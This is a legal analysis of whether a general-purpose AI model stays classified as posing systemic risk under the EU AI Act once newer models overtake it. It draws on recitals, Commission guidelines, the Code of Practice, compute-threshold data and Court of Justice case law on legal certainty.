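According to recital 111, people may understand a model's capabilities better after launch. This is little help in deciding which date's frontier to compare the model against. But under the placement reading, an evaluator must still be able to use evidence that emerges after launch, or the test would ignore the capabilities that the recital describes.

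Using later evidence under the placement reading can make the comparison lopsided. For example, users might discover in 2026 a prompting technique that gets far better results from models released in 2024. An evaluator assessing a 2024 model might count these results as capabilities the model always had. But the definition compares them with capabilities "recorded" in the leading models, and in 2024 nobody had recorded what those models could do with the new technique. The model could then match the 2024 frontier only because the evaluator tested it with a better technique than anyone had used on the leading models. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to use the same techniques on all the models, which fits the word "recorded" less well. The continuous reading avoids the problem because it compares today's evidence about the model with today's evidence about the leading models.

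Recital 111 also slightly supports the placement reading. It allows thresholds and benchmarks to take account of how the model "will be placed on the market" and how many users it "may affect". The future tense suggests that the legislators pictured an assessment shortly before launch. But they may just have had the usual case in mind, and most models will reach the threshold before launch on any reading.

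Recital 110 says that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach and "can arise along the entire lifecycle of the model". Under Recital 114, providers should evaluate models "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", and then "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks". These recitals are weak support for the continuous reading, because "continuously" describes what a provider must do once its model is in the upper tier, and that duty could follow from a single classification.

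If anything, recital 114 supports a lasting status. Providers' measures should cover "the entire model's lifecycle", but on the continuous reading most providers would stop taking them partway through, when a better model appeared. Supporters of that reading can answer that the recital applies to models only while they are "presenting systemic risks". Even so, the legislators seem to have expected providers to take on these duties before launch and keep them until they retire the model.

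### The missing exit rule

The EU had recently written explicit rules for ending a company's special status into two other laws on large technology companies. Article 33 of the Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, gives extra duties to online platforms that the Commission designates because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission must end the designation if a platform stays below the threshold for an uninterrupted year, and the duties stop four months after it notifies the provider. The threshold follows the EU's population, so if it rose to 47 million, a platform with a steady 46 million users would lose its status after a year. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) regulates "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms businesses depend on to reach customers. Under its Article 4, the Commission may amend or repeal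 a designation "at any moment" if the facts have changed substantially, and it must review every gatekeeper's status at least every three years. The European Commission reports that in 2025 it used this power to remove a service from a gatekeeper's designation for the first time, because the company no longer met the numerical thresholds.

The Digital Markets Act is the closer parallel, because the AI Act's drafters appear to have borrowed from it. Article 3(5) of that law lets a company present "with its notification, sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it should "exceptionally" escape designation, and Article 52(2) of the AI Act uses the same expressions. If the drafters worked from Article 3, they would probably have seen the rules on review, which come right after it. They adopted the procedure for designation and rebuttal but left out the general review, which makes it less likely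 that they simply forgot that companies might later want a designation removed.

But the silence has another possible explanation. In both older laws, a company acquires its status through a Commission decision, which normally stands until someone repeals it, so those laws needed exit rules. The AI Act follows the same pattern for models the Commission designates under Article 52(4), which can be reassessed. Models classified under Article 51(1)(a) acquire their status directly from the law, so the drafters may have thought that the status would also end without a decision. They may also have seen little need for an exit rule because companies often replace an AI model within a year or two, whereas they often run a platform for decades.

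The Act gives most providers no procedure for leaving the upper tier. This silence makes a regular, automatic exit less plausible, but it does not show that the status is permanent. A provider that thinks its model has left the tier has no form to submit, and the Commission has no deadline to reply. If the provider stops its risk assessments and the Commission later disagrees, the provider will have been in breach since the day it stopped.

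## The Commission's interpretation and practice

The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so providers have to take its view of the comparison date into account long before the Court of Justice rules on it. The Commission has published that view mainly in questions and answers from early 2025 and in formal guidelines from later that year. It does not state outright in either document whether a model stops being classified as posing systemic risk when other models surpass it.

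### "At any given point in time"

The European Commission's questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (online in March 2025), come closest to the continuous reading. The Commission describes systemic risks as risks from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from other models with an equivalent impact. It adds that the Act classifies a model as having systemic risk if it is one of the most advanced "at that point in time".

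This wording is compatible with both readings. Someone who takes it literally can pick any day, ask which models lead the field on that day, and get a different answer from the year before. But the day of a model's launch is also a point in time, and the Commission does not specify who picks the day, so supporters of the placement reading can accept the wording in full. The Commission's paraphrase of the definition, which refers to the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models "so far", is also compatible with both readings. It fits the idea of a running record, but an evaluator can consult such a record on launch day too.

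The Commission also writes that the class of models "may change over time". This alone proves little, because the class changes whenever a company launches a new leading model, even if no older model leaves. But the Commission attributes the change to both the evolving state of the art and "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models".

The Commission's remark about societal adaptation is its clearest hint that models can leave the upper tier, since adaptation cannot bring a model into it. Suppose a model from 2024 writes convincing phishing emails, and by 2027 mail filters catch nearly all of them. The model is then less dangerous even though it has not changed, which is a reason to release it from the extra duties, or at least to set a higher threshold for new models.

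It is still only a hint, and it fits the Act badly because Article 3(64) compares models with one another, not with society's defences. If society adapted perfectly and no more capable models appeared, the leading models would still be the most advanced and would stay in the upper tier. Adaptation has no obvious place in the capability test, though it could matter when the Commission adjusts the compute threshold or reassesses a designated model.

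The page is an unsigned explanation on a website, in which the Commission promised to clarify classification later. It did so in the guidelines, but their passages on classification don't use the phrase "at any given point in time" or mention societal adaptation. The closest they come is a remark that the level will change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve". The Commission may have reconsidered the earlier phrases, or different officials may have written the guidelines.

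### The 2025 guidelines and their legal weight

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) appeared in draft on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. The Commission approved only the draft's content that day. Formal adoption had to wait for the translations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The final text followed on 19 November 2025. Its Slovak version, *Usmernenie k AI modelu na vseobecne ucely*, has the same substance as the July draft on when a model gains or loses the status.

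The paragraph numbers did change, partly because the draft had given the number 21 to a line inside an example. Many commentaries from 2025 use the draft's numbers, so it helps to have both:

| Subject | July 2025 draft | November 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| A provider's later changes to its own model | 23 | 22 |
| When the status begins | 27 | 26 |
| Whether the level of capability is fixed | 38 | 37 |
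| Date for judging a rebuttal | 39 | 38 |
| Effects of accepting or rejecting a rebuttal | 41 and 42 | 40 |

The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines do not bind providers or the Court of Justice, so the Court could adopt a reading that the Commission has rejected. The guidelines still matter a great deal in practice because the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them. A provider that disagrees may act on its own interpretation, but it should expect to have to defend it.

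### A moving level and a set date for rebuttals

In paragraph 37 of the final text, the Commission expects the level that counts as high-impact to change, and "does not consider it to refer to a fixed level of capabilities". It gives no score, benchmark or list of leading models to show where the level is now. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) points out that this leaves the Commission broad leeway to decide which models are the most advanced.

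Only paragraph 38 of the guidelines specifies a date for comparing a model with others. When a provider argues that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, the Commission assesses whether the model is "amongst the most advanced models at the time of notification". Notification can come very early in a model's life, because the Commission wants providers to estimate their training compute before the main training run starts, and a high enough estimate triggers the duty to notify.

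A provider that wants to rebut the presumption must then submit whatever it knows about the model's achieved or anticipated capabilities. If the model does not exist yet, the provider must submit forecast benchmark scores, for example from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller training runs. The provider bears the burden of producing the evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond.

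Because paragraph 38 fixes the date for the comparison, the result does not depend on how quickly the Commission decides. If a provider notifies in March and the Commission decides in September, models that rivals released over the summer do not count. The drawback is that, while the frontier is rising, a provider that notifies early faces a lower threshold for high-impact capabilities.

The Commission also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which adds a fixed number to a test that is supposed to change as models advance. Suppose future leading models take 10^27 FLOP to train. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be at five times the threshold, which would count against its provider, even though the leading models used twenty times as much compute. The Commission could correct for this, since it also considers how well compute indicates whether a model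 is among the most advanced.

Paragraph 38 does not establish that the Commission has adopted the notification-date reading for all models. According to a footnote, until the Commission adopts a delegated act, a provider must notify only if its model meets the compute threshold or if it substantially modifies a model already in the upper tier. A new model that matches the frontier with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP of training belongs to the upper tier, but its provider therefore has no duty to notify, and there may never be a notification date. Some other date must apply to such a model, but the guidelines do not specify one.

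### When the status begins

Under paragraph 26, a model belongs to the upper tier "from the moment when" it meets either of the conditions in Article 51(1), and its provider must comply from then on. On the Commission's reading, that moment can come during training, before market placement. It can also come long afterwards, because the Commission tells providers below the threshold to monitor their compute "throughout the model's entire lifecycle".

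A late start is possible because the Commission has a broad notion of a single model. In its view, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, in which developers build general abilities from a huge amount of data. Anything the same provider later does to the model, before or after launch, belongs to that lifecycle and does not create a new model.

This makes the placement reading much less attractive, because it supports the assumption, used for model Y in the invented example, that an upgraded model keeps its original placement date. If Y's total training compute stayed below 10^25 FLOP even after the upgrade, no presumption would apply either, and under the placement reading the Commission could bring Y into the upper tier only by designating it.

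If the Commission had treated each major upgrade as a new model, the placement reading would have covered Y, because each version would have had its own launch date. A supporter of that reading could therefore keep it and reject paragraph 22, since the Act does not define where one model ends and the next begins, but they would then disagree with the Commission on two points.

The answer also depends on who does the extra training. In its published answers about the guidelines, the European Commission says that another company becomes the provider of a modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If a model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and its own provider adds 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, it is still the same model with the same launch date. If another company adds the same amount of training to the published weights, that company becomes a provider with its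 own duty to notify, and the Commission would judge any rebuttal against the frontier on the modified model's launch date.

### Whether an overtaken model can leave

Paragraph 26 specifies when the status begins but not when it ends. Under the guidelines, the status can end in two situations: when the Commission accepts a provider's rebuttal, and when it reassesses a model that it designated for having equivalent capabilities or impact.

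After a successful rebuttal, the model is "no longer classified" as one with systemic risk, and the extra duties end when the Commission informs the provider. Presenting arguments does not suspend the duties, so they apply in full until then. Suppose a model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train but was never near the frontier. Its provider has the extra duties from the day the model crosses the threshold until the Commission's decision arrives, even if the decision confirms that the provider was right from the start.

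The Commission thinks that the duties for models above the threshold end only through a decision, even if the model lacks high-impact capabilities. This counts against an automatic exit, because it would be odd to make the provider of a model that was never advanced wait for a decision while letting the provider of a former leader simply stop complying. Supporters of the continuous reading can reply that the first provider has to wait only because of the compute presumption. A model below 10^25 FLOP faces no presumption, so the Commission has nothing to decide when rivals overtake the model. The reply works, but only for the small group of models that reached the frontier with unusually little computation.

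Even after the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially or are going to, or if the decision rested on seriously incomplete or incorrect information. Progress by rivals would probably not trigger this duty, since it only leaves the model further behind, but an upgrade to the model could. The Commission would then presumably compare the upgraded model with the frontier at the time of the second notification, though paragraph 38 does not mention second notifications.

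Providers whose arguments failed do not have the same right. The Act has no exit procedure for most models, and the guidelines do not add one. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a page on how to submit documents to the AI Office, lists notifications, incident reports, safety documents and requests for reassessment under Article 52(5). It has no category for reporting that a model classified by its capabilities no longer matches the most advanced models. The guidelines do not even offer reassessment to a provider whose model the Commission designated because the provider failed to notify it.

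The best argument for exit comes from paragraph 37. There the Commission treats having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being among the most advanced models, and expects the required level to change as capabilities increase. On this wording, an existing model that falls below the new level is no longer among the most advanced and so no longer has high-impact capabilities. But the paragraph is in the part on contesting a classification, just before the sentence about the time of notification. The Commission may have meant only that a score high enough to defeat a rebuttal in 2025 might be too low to defeat one in 2027.

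The guidelines fit the entry-only reading better than any other, since models can enter the systemic-risk category at any time and leave only through a decision. But the Commission never states that being overtaken by more advanced models is irrelevant. It plans to review the guidelines in light of practical experience and new judgments, so it could still settle the question either way.

### Lighter reporting for a provider's older models

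The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a chapter of the voluntary code that providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, offers some indirect evidence. Signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report for each model with systemic risk, describing the model's risks and safeguards and explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update this report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable models on the market, unless, for instance, the model has not changed since the last report. Once the signatory has released more capable models, the six-month schedule no longer applies to the older one. The signatory must still update the older model's report if something seriously undermines the case that its risks are acceptable, such as further training or a serious incident.

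This arrangement implies that a model can fall behind its provider's newer models and still be subject to the extra duties. The signatories recognise that the whole chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk, so a model on the lighter schedule must still be classified as one. A lighter schedule would be less necessary if models lost that classification soon after better ones appeared.

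But this is weak evidence for a lasting status, because the Code compares a model with the same company's other models, while the Act compares it with all companies' models. A leading company's second-best model may be ahead of most rivals' best and would then stay in the upper tier even on the continuous reading, so the lighter schedule is useful for such models on any reading. The European Commission also explained in its questions and answers that the Code should not define the Act's key concepts or update the criteria for classification. The Code's drafters therefore had no mandate to decide when a model leaves the upper tier.

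Under the Code, a signatory may have little new to report for long periods about an unchanged older model, though it must still track incidents and protect the model. This weakens one practical objection to a lasting status, that companies would have to keep producing full reports on models that hardly matter any more.

### The review of the compute threshold

The Commission could remove many overtaken models from the presumption by raising the threshold. In 2025, it said that an update would be meant to ensure the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models", and that it might change the number or add further thresholds.

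In mid-2025, industry lobbyists asked for the compute threshold to be raised to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the duties began to apply on 2 August. They argued that the existing threshold would cover less capable models than the legislators intended. The Commission did not change the threshold in its July guidelines. A pool of outside experts also advised the Commission on classification from September 2024 to June 2025, according to JRC (2025), an announcement by its Joint Research Centre. The centre published six of their reports in October 2025, including one on training compute thresholds.

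Reviewing the threshold was on the Commission's agenda for 2026 but was not a top priority. MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* describes the year's focus as procedural rules for general-purpose models, regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings for testing AI systems) and the AI Office's role in market surveillance. LexisNexis's summary of the same priorities includes a review of the threshold. By April, however, the Commission had not committed to an update, despite the pressure from national governments that Bertuzzi reported.

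As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted any delegated act on the threshold or on benchmarks. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, as they stood in August, listed the threshold among the parts of the Act that the Commission may change, but mentioned no change to it.

This delay makes the date of comparison more important. As training runs grow, more models that are far from the frontier cross 10^25 FLOP, and their providers can avoid the extra duties only through a successful rebuttal. The Commission judges a new model's rebuttal against the frontier at notification, so the provider of an ordinary model has a reasonable chance of succeeding. The provider of an older model that was among the best when notified has no comparable opportunity, even if the two models are now equally capable.

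### First enforcement steps and the missing list

The Commission gained new enforcement powers in August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August. These requests do not oblige anyone to accept a particular date for comparing a model with the most advanced models, and the Commission has not published a decision that applies such a date to a named model.

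The Commission also does not appear to have published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52(6) requires. The "first list" announced in its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* names more than 180 organisations that signed a different code, on the transparency of AI-generated content.

The list of models would be the best available evidence of the Commission's practice if the Commission kept it up to date and gave reasons for removals. The removal of an overtaken model without a formal decision would strongly suggest that the Commission follows the continuous reading. An old model that stayed on the list would be harder to interpret, because the compute presumption might apply to it or the Commission might not have removed it yet.

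## The purpose of the rules and the risk of overtaken models

The Commission has not published a decision on an overtaken model, so a court deciding such a case would have to consider the purpose of the upper tier. The Act supports two accounts of that purpose, and each favours a different reading.

On one account, the extra duties are a precaution. Nobody can be sure what a new leading model can do, so its provider has to test it, monitor it and report what goes wrong. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, thinks the Act uses systemic risk as a stand-in for uncertainty about the effects of general-purpose AI, and criticises it for doing so. He quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote that nuclear power systems had not had enough time to "express themselves", and makes a similar point about AI. If this is the purpose, the duties should pass from older models to the newest ones.

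On the other account, the duties exist to prevent large-scale harm, whichever model causes it. A model that can help someone attack a power grid should then stay in the upper tier for as long as it can do so. Article 3(65) contains both ideas, because it requires a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact.

The placement reading fits poorly with both accounts of the rules' purpose when a provider upgrades a model after launch, because the upgraded model is less familiar and may be more dangerous. The notification-date reading has the same problem if the provider never notifies the Commission of the upgrade. The harder choice is between the continuous reading, which releases a model from the rules once rivals overtake it, and the entry-only reading, which keeps it under them.

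### Reasons to let the status lapse

By the time rivals overtake a model, millions of people may have used it for a year or more. Researchers have published its weaknesses, and its provider has seen how people misuse it. Heim and Koessler think that if experience shows the models above a compute threshold pose limited risks, regulators should raise the threshold and companies should be able to drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

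But people learn nothing about the older model from a rival's launch. A model could lose its lead a month after launch, when people still know little about it, or keep that lead for two years. People may also learn from experience that a model is more dangerous than its provider thought. And Perrow was writing about an industry that was already decades old, so a year or two of use may not be enough to reveal rare failures.

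The second reason is that society adapts, as the Commission suggested in its early questions and answers. Heim and Koessler mention that even if a model stays the same, the number of people willing and able to misuse AI can change, and so can institutions' ability to cope with attacks and failures. Defenders can use newer models to find and fix flaws that an older model could exploit.

However, adaptation can be slow to reach the people who need it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It found where to attack by working backwards from security patches that defenders had written but that had not yet reached users. GLM 5.3 was not the leading model, since the same newsletter reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new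 record on Epoch's capability index. This is one test on one browser, but it shows that a model doesn't have to be the best to be useful to an attacker.

A third argument is that an older model adds little danger once better ones are available. If a criminal can use the 2026 model, supervising the 2024 model prevents almost no harm. This is probably the best argument for the continuous reading because, unlike the other two, it depends directly on rivals' progress.

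This reasoning assumes that criminals can use the best model as easily as the older one. Suppose an unprotected older model gives a criminal a 10% chance of success. A newer model would give him a 30% chance, but its safeguards block 19 out of 20 attempts, which leaves 1.5%, so he would choose the older model. On the continuous reading, the provider of an overtaken model also no longer has a duty under Article 55 to reduce systemic risks. This could lead to weaker safeguards and make the older model more attractive to criminals.

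The argument also fails when many providers rely on it at once. If ten older models are equally useful to an attacker, each provider can truthfully say that exempting its own model from the duties makes no difference because the other nine remain, but exempting all ten could make a large difference.

Finally, supervisors have limited time, but the status does not oblige the AI Office to spend equal time on every model. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and studying models that few customers still choose would be a poor use of their time. Because the status puts duties on the provider, the office could ignore an old model for years and still receive a report if something went seriously wrong.

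The burden on providers is a more serious concern. Carey points out that the Act sorts general-purpose models into only two groups, those with systemic risk and those without, instead of using the graduated approach it applies to AI systems. An overtaken model cannot move to a middle tier with lighter duties. The reduced reporting schedule in the Code of Practice eases the burden but doesn't remove the legal duties.

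### Reasons to keep it

The main objection to letting a model's classification lapse is that the model's power to cause harm does not fall when a stronger model appears. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call this the "moving target problem". New models cause older ones to lose their classification even though the older models' risks and uses have not changed. They add that when progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models count as the most advanced.

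Hacker and colleagues present this as a defect of the Act, so they evidently accept the continuous reading of the definition, though they don't discuss the alternatives. If the text allows another reading, their criticism gives a court a reason to choose it. They also think the Digital Services Act largely avoids the problem, because an older platform can keep its special status when a more advanced one appears.

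Another reason to keep the duties is that a model may gain customers for years after it stops being the best, especially if it is cheap or already built into other companies' products. Hacker and colleagues describe how a single model can support hundreds of applications, so that one flaw can affect hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. A bank that still uses the older model remains exposed to its flaws even when a better model is available.

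Supporters of the continuous reading can fairly reply that the Commission can designate a widely used model under Article 51(1)(b). Reach is already among the criteria for designation, and MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists it among the subjects of the Joint Research Centre's reports. Heim and Koessler also suggest combining compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models, but note that nobody can count users before launch. Designation avoids this problem because it can happen after launch, but it requires a decision. A model would leave the upper tier automatically when rivals overtook it, and would return only if a small team noticed the problem and had time to build a case.

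Once a company has published a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 405B, it can't recall the copies, and anyone who has one can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The risk therefore lasts as long as people keep the files.

It is less clear that lasting duties would help. The provider can no longer control the copies, and the most valuable tests happen before release, when a leading model is in the upper tier under the continuous reading too. After release, the provider can do little more than retest the model with new techniques, warn users and report serious incidents.

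The stronger form of the point concerns models that a company publishes late. A provider could sell access to a leading model for eight months, wait until rivals overtake it, and then publish the weights. Publication is the step that nobody can undo, but on the continuous reading the provider would by then have no duty to assess systemic risks before taking it. On the entry-only reading, it would. (A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would still face the compute presumption, so the gap mainly affects models below the threshold.)

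The argument from harm would justify covering more models than the entry-only reading does. In the invented example, that reading keeps model X in the upper tier but leaves out the newer model Z, which scores higher and is presumably at least as dangerous. Only a fixed standard would cover both, and the Act's wording almost rules that out. Some of Hacker and colleagues' own examples, such as image models that people use to make fake nude pictures, involve models that were never at the frontier, so keeping overtaken models in the tier would not cover them.

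The entry-only reading is still defensible as a partial measure. Formerly leading models are more likely than others to have many users, and their providers have already built the testing and reporting systems that the duties require, which cost less to maintain than to build.

On balance, the purpose of the rules supports releasing old models from their duties at some point, but not automatically when a better model appears. Good reasons for release include that people understand the model, that defences have caught up, and that hardly anyone still uses it. Somebody has to check these things, and a rival's launch is a poor substitute for checking. This favours the entry-only reading, with the reservation that the Act provides a reassessment procedure only for designated models. Some providers of other models will therefore carry duties that no longer do any good, but this is probably less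 harmful than wrongly releasing a model that can still do serious damage.

### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are "necessary but not sufficient" for classifying a model as one with systemic risk, and that the model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. The discussion so far has assumed that these capabilities are sufficient.

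They argue from purpose and context. If capability alone were enough, they say, a leading model would belong to the upper tier even if it posed no systemic risk, for instance because its safeguards were nearly perfect. They find that result hard to reconcile with the category being named after systemic risk and the term having its own definition.

The literal wording of Article 51(1) counts against Hacker and colleagues' reading. A model is classified as one with systemic risk if it meets "any of the following conditions", the first of which is having high-impact capabilities, and the article adds no second test. Hacker and colleagues admit that the provision reads this way at first glance. The Commission's guidelines also follow the literal wording, since they apply the classification from the moment a model meets either condition.

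Article 52(2) partly supports both sides. A provider can argue that a model with the required capabilities presents no systemic risks, so capability cannot always be decisive. But the provider can succeed only "exceptionally", and no exception would be needed if risk were an ordinary part of the test. The most natural interpretation is that capability is normally enough, with a narrow exception for models that present no systemic risks.

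The example of near-perfect safeguards has a further problem. If a provider reduced the risks enough for its model to leave the tier, its duty to maintain the safeguards would also end. It could then weaken them, which would put the model back in the tier.

If a court accepted the argument anyway, the date of comparison would matter less on some readings than on others. The table covers cases where no compute presumption applies and the court judges a model's risk as it is today.

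| Model today | Continuous, capability enough | Continuous, risk also required | Entry-only, capability enough | Entry-only, risk also required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the frontier, no systemic risk | In | Out | In | Out |
| Overtaken, risk unchanged | Out | Out | In | In |
| Overtaken, risk gone | Out | Out | In | Out |

The extra requirement would remove the main disadvantage of the entry-only reading, because a former leader could leave once its risk had gone. It would not fix the continuous reading, under which an overtaken model would still fail to meet a necessary condition, however dangerous it remained.

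But this depends on what Article 3(65) means by a risk "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider three interpretations. If the word refers to a whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, very little would qualify, because older models pose the same kinds of risk. If the capabilities only have to be present in the most advanced models, not exclusive to them, even risks from ordinary text generation could qualify. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broad interpretation, but conclude that the law supports a middle one, in which a risk is specific if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.

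Under that interpretation, the date of comparison matters again. Suppose leading models in 2025 raise an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 10%, while ordinary models leave it at 1%. The risk is specific to the leading models. By 2027, ordinary models raise the chance to 10% too. The 2025 models are as dangerous as before, but unless a court makes the comparison as of 2025, their risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models, and the "In" for an overtaken model with unchanged risk would become "Out" even on the entry-only reading. The risk would fall outside the legal definition because it had become more common, which is hard to reconcile with a law meant to prevent harm.

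Hacker and colleagues would prefer to change the law so that it defines systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models, and separately states which models have the extra duties. Legislators could select those models by training compute, benchmark scores, provider size or release date. Legislators would then be choosing openly where to spend effort, without implying that other models are safe.

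### How many models are above the threshold

Whether the rules can concentrate on a few leading models also depends on how many models are in the upper tier. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, thinks that Article 51 works in practice only if the authorities can follow a small, familiar group of companies. Most models in the upper tier probably fall under the compute presumption, so the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP roughly indicates the tier's size.

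The research institute Epoch AI had identified 33 such models by mid-2025. It listed another 22 that it believed were below the threshold but could not rule out. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* dates the first, GPT-4, to March 2023, and counts about two new ones a month during 2024. At that pace, the total would reach around 70 by the end of 2026. The total has probably risen faster, since Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

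These counts are approximate because many companies do not publish their training compute. When Epoch lacks direct evidence, it often estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch used benchmark scores to estimate 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus, so an error of average size could mean the model's actual compute was below the threshold.

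Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how quickly the numbers will grow. The researchers first projected the size of the largest training run from trends in investment, hardware prices and training time. They then assumed that other models would be spread out below it much as in the past, and counted those above a given line. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's, the results were:

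| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

All of these models would also exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the figures are minimums for the number of models above it. The forecast covers only notable models and counts a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one. This is close to the Commission's view that a provider's later work on a model does not create a new model.

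A threshold tied to the largest training run would give very different results. In Epoch's median scenario, the annual number of notable models using more than a tenth of the largest run's compute grows by only 11% a year and reaches 11 in 2030. This figure is an input assumption based on a weak historical trend, and the other two scenarios use 3 and 56, but the contrast is still large.

The models on Epoch's list show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In a 2026 overview, Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or fifty times the EU threshold. Of the 25 models on the earlier list with a numerical estimate, only six reach a tenth of Grok 4's training compute.

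The 2026 overview neither confirms nor refutes the forecast. It estimates that training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year, slightly faster than the 4.6-fold growth in the median scenario. But at that rate, a model trained with clearly more compute than Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, should have appeared by now. Either the largest training runs have grown more slowly or companies no longer publish enough for outsiders to estimate their compute.

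A tier with hundreds of models would no longer be limited to the "most advanced" in any ordinary sense. Epoch concludes that regulators will have to handle that many models or raise the threshold over time. Heim and Koessler add that as computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold starts to cover smaller companies, which find the duties more burdensome.

Most of this growth has little to do with the date of comparison, so it supports the continuous reading less than it seems to. Many of the new models above 10^25 FLOP will never have been near the frontier, and the Commission can deal with them under either reading by accepting rebuttals or raising the threshold. The date matters for models that were once at the frontier but have been overtaken, and there are far fewer of these. If ten models a year reached the frontier, the entry-only reading would put fifty of them in the tier after five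 years, or fewer if providers withdrew some. The continuous reading would keep perhaps the latest ten. The entry-only reading would therefore leave a small team with many models to oversee, but not hundreds.

Tying the threshold to the largest training run would keep the tier small, but it would raise the same question about timing. GPT-4 was the first known model above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch estimates that its training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a twentieth of Grok 4's total. GPT-4 would qualify if the Commission compared it with the largest run at its release, but not if the Commission used the largest run today.

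## Legal certainty and the date of assessment

If GPT-4's status depended on the largest training run of the day, OpenAI could not work it out from what it had done itself and would have to follow what xAI and Google were training. Under the EU principle of legal certainty, companies must be able to find out what the law requires of them and plan for it. The Court of Justice takes this into account when a provision has more than one possible meaning.

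### What the Court requires

The Court of Justice usually says that legal certainty requires rules to be clear and precise and their effects foreseeable, above all where they burden people or companies. *Legal Certainty in Tax and Customs Judgments of the Court of Justice*, an article in *EC Tax Review*, calls the principle most important in tax and customs law because applying the rules there has financial consequences. Classifying an AI model also has financial consequences, since a provider that wrongly places its model in the lower tier risks a fine.

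A leading case on fines is *AC-Treuhand* (2015). The Commission fined a Swiss consultancy for organising meetings of a cartel of plastics-additive makers, although the consultancy sold no additives itself. The firm argued that nobody could have foreseen that the ban on cartels covered consultants. Diaz Abad (2023) explains in *Case law of the CJEU on the Rule of Law* that a person must be able to know "what acts and omissions will make him criminally liable". Judges may still clarify a rule case by case, as long as the result was reasonably foreseeable when the person acted. The consultancy lost, partly because the Court expects professional firms to take legal advice.

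A vague term does not necessarily breach legal certainty. *CJEU Case C-590/24 / Judgment*, a page from the EU's fundamental rights agency, reports a ruling on a national duty of impartiality that carried a criminal penalty but had no detailed criteria. The Court accepted such a duty if those concerned can work out from the wording, and from the courts' ordinary methods of interpretation, what would make them liable. "High-impact capabilities" would probably pass this test, even without a date of comparison. But in *Könecke* (1984) the Court also held that a penalty, even a non-criminal one, needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis, so a first fine that depended on that date would be open to challenge.

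Two related rules protect people who have already acted. In *Racke* (1979), a case about charges on imported wine, the Court held that an EU measure generally cannot take effect before its publication. It allowed exceptions only where the measure respects people's legitimate expectations and its purpose demands the earlier date. Those expectations are hard to establish. An authority must have given the person "precise assurances", according to *Good things to remember about the EU principles of protection of legitimate* (2020), a summary of the case law by the tax news site VATupdate. The Commission's early remark that models count as the most advanced "at any given point in time" is much too vague to be such an assurance, so a provider that stopped its risk assessments because of it could not expect the Court's protection.

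### How much a provider must be able to find out

Two recent judgments on thresholds seem to point in opposite directions. In 2020 the American company Illumina announced that it would buy Grail, a developer of blood tests for cancer. Grail had no turnover in Europe, so the deal fell below every threshold for merger review, but the Commission examined it anyway at the request of national authorities. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), the Court annulled the Commission's decisions to accept those requests and held that companies "must be able easily to determine" whether they need to submit a deal for review. MLex's *Illumina's EU court win sees judges stand up for dealmakers' rights* quotes the judges as saying that turnover thresholds are of "cardinal importance".

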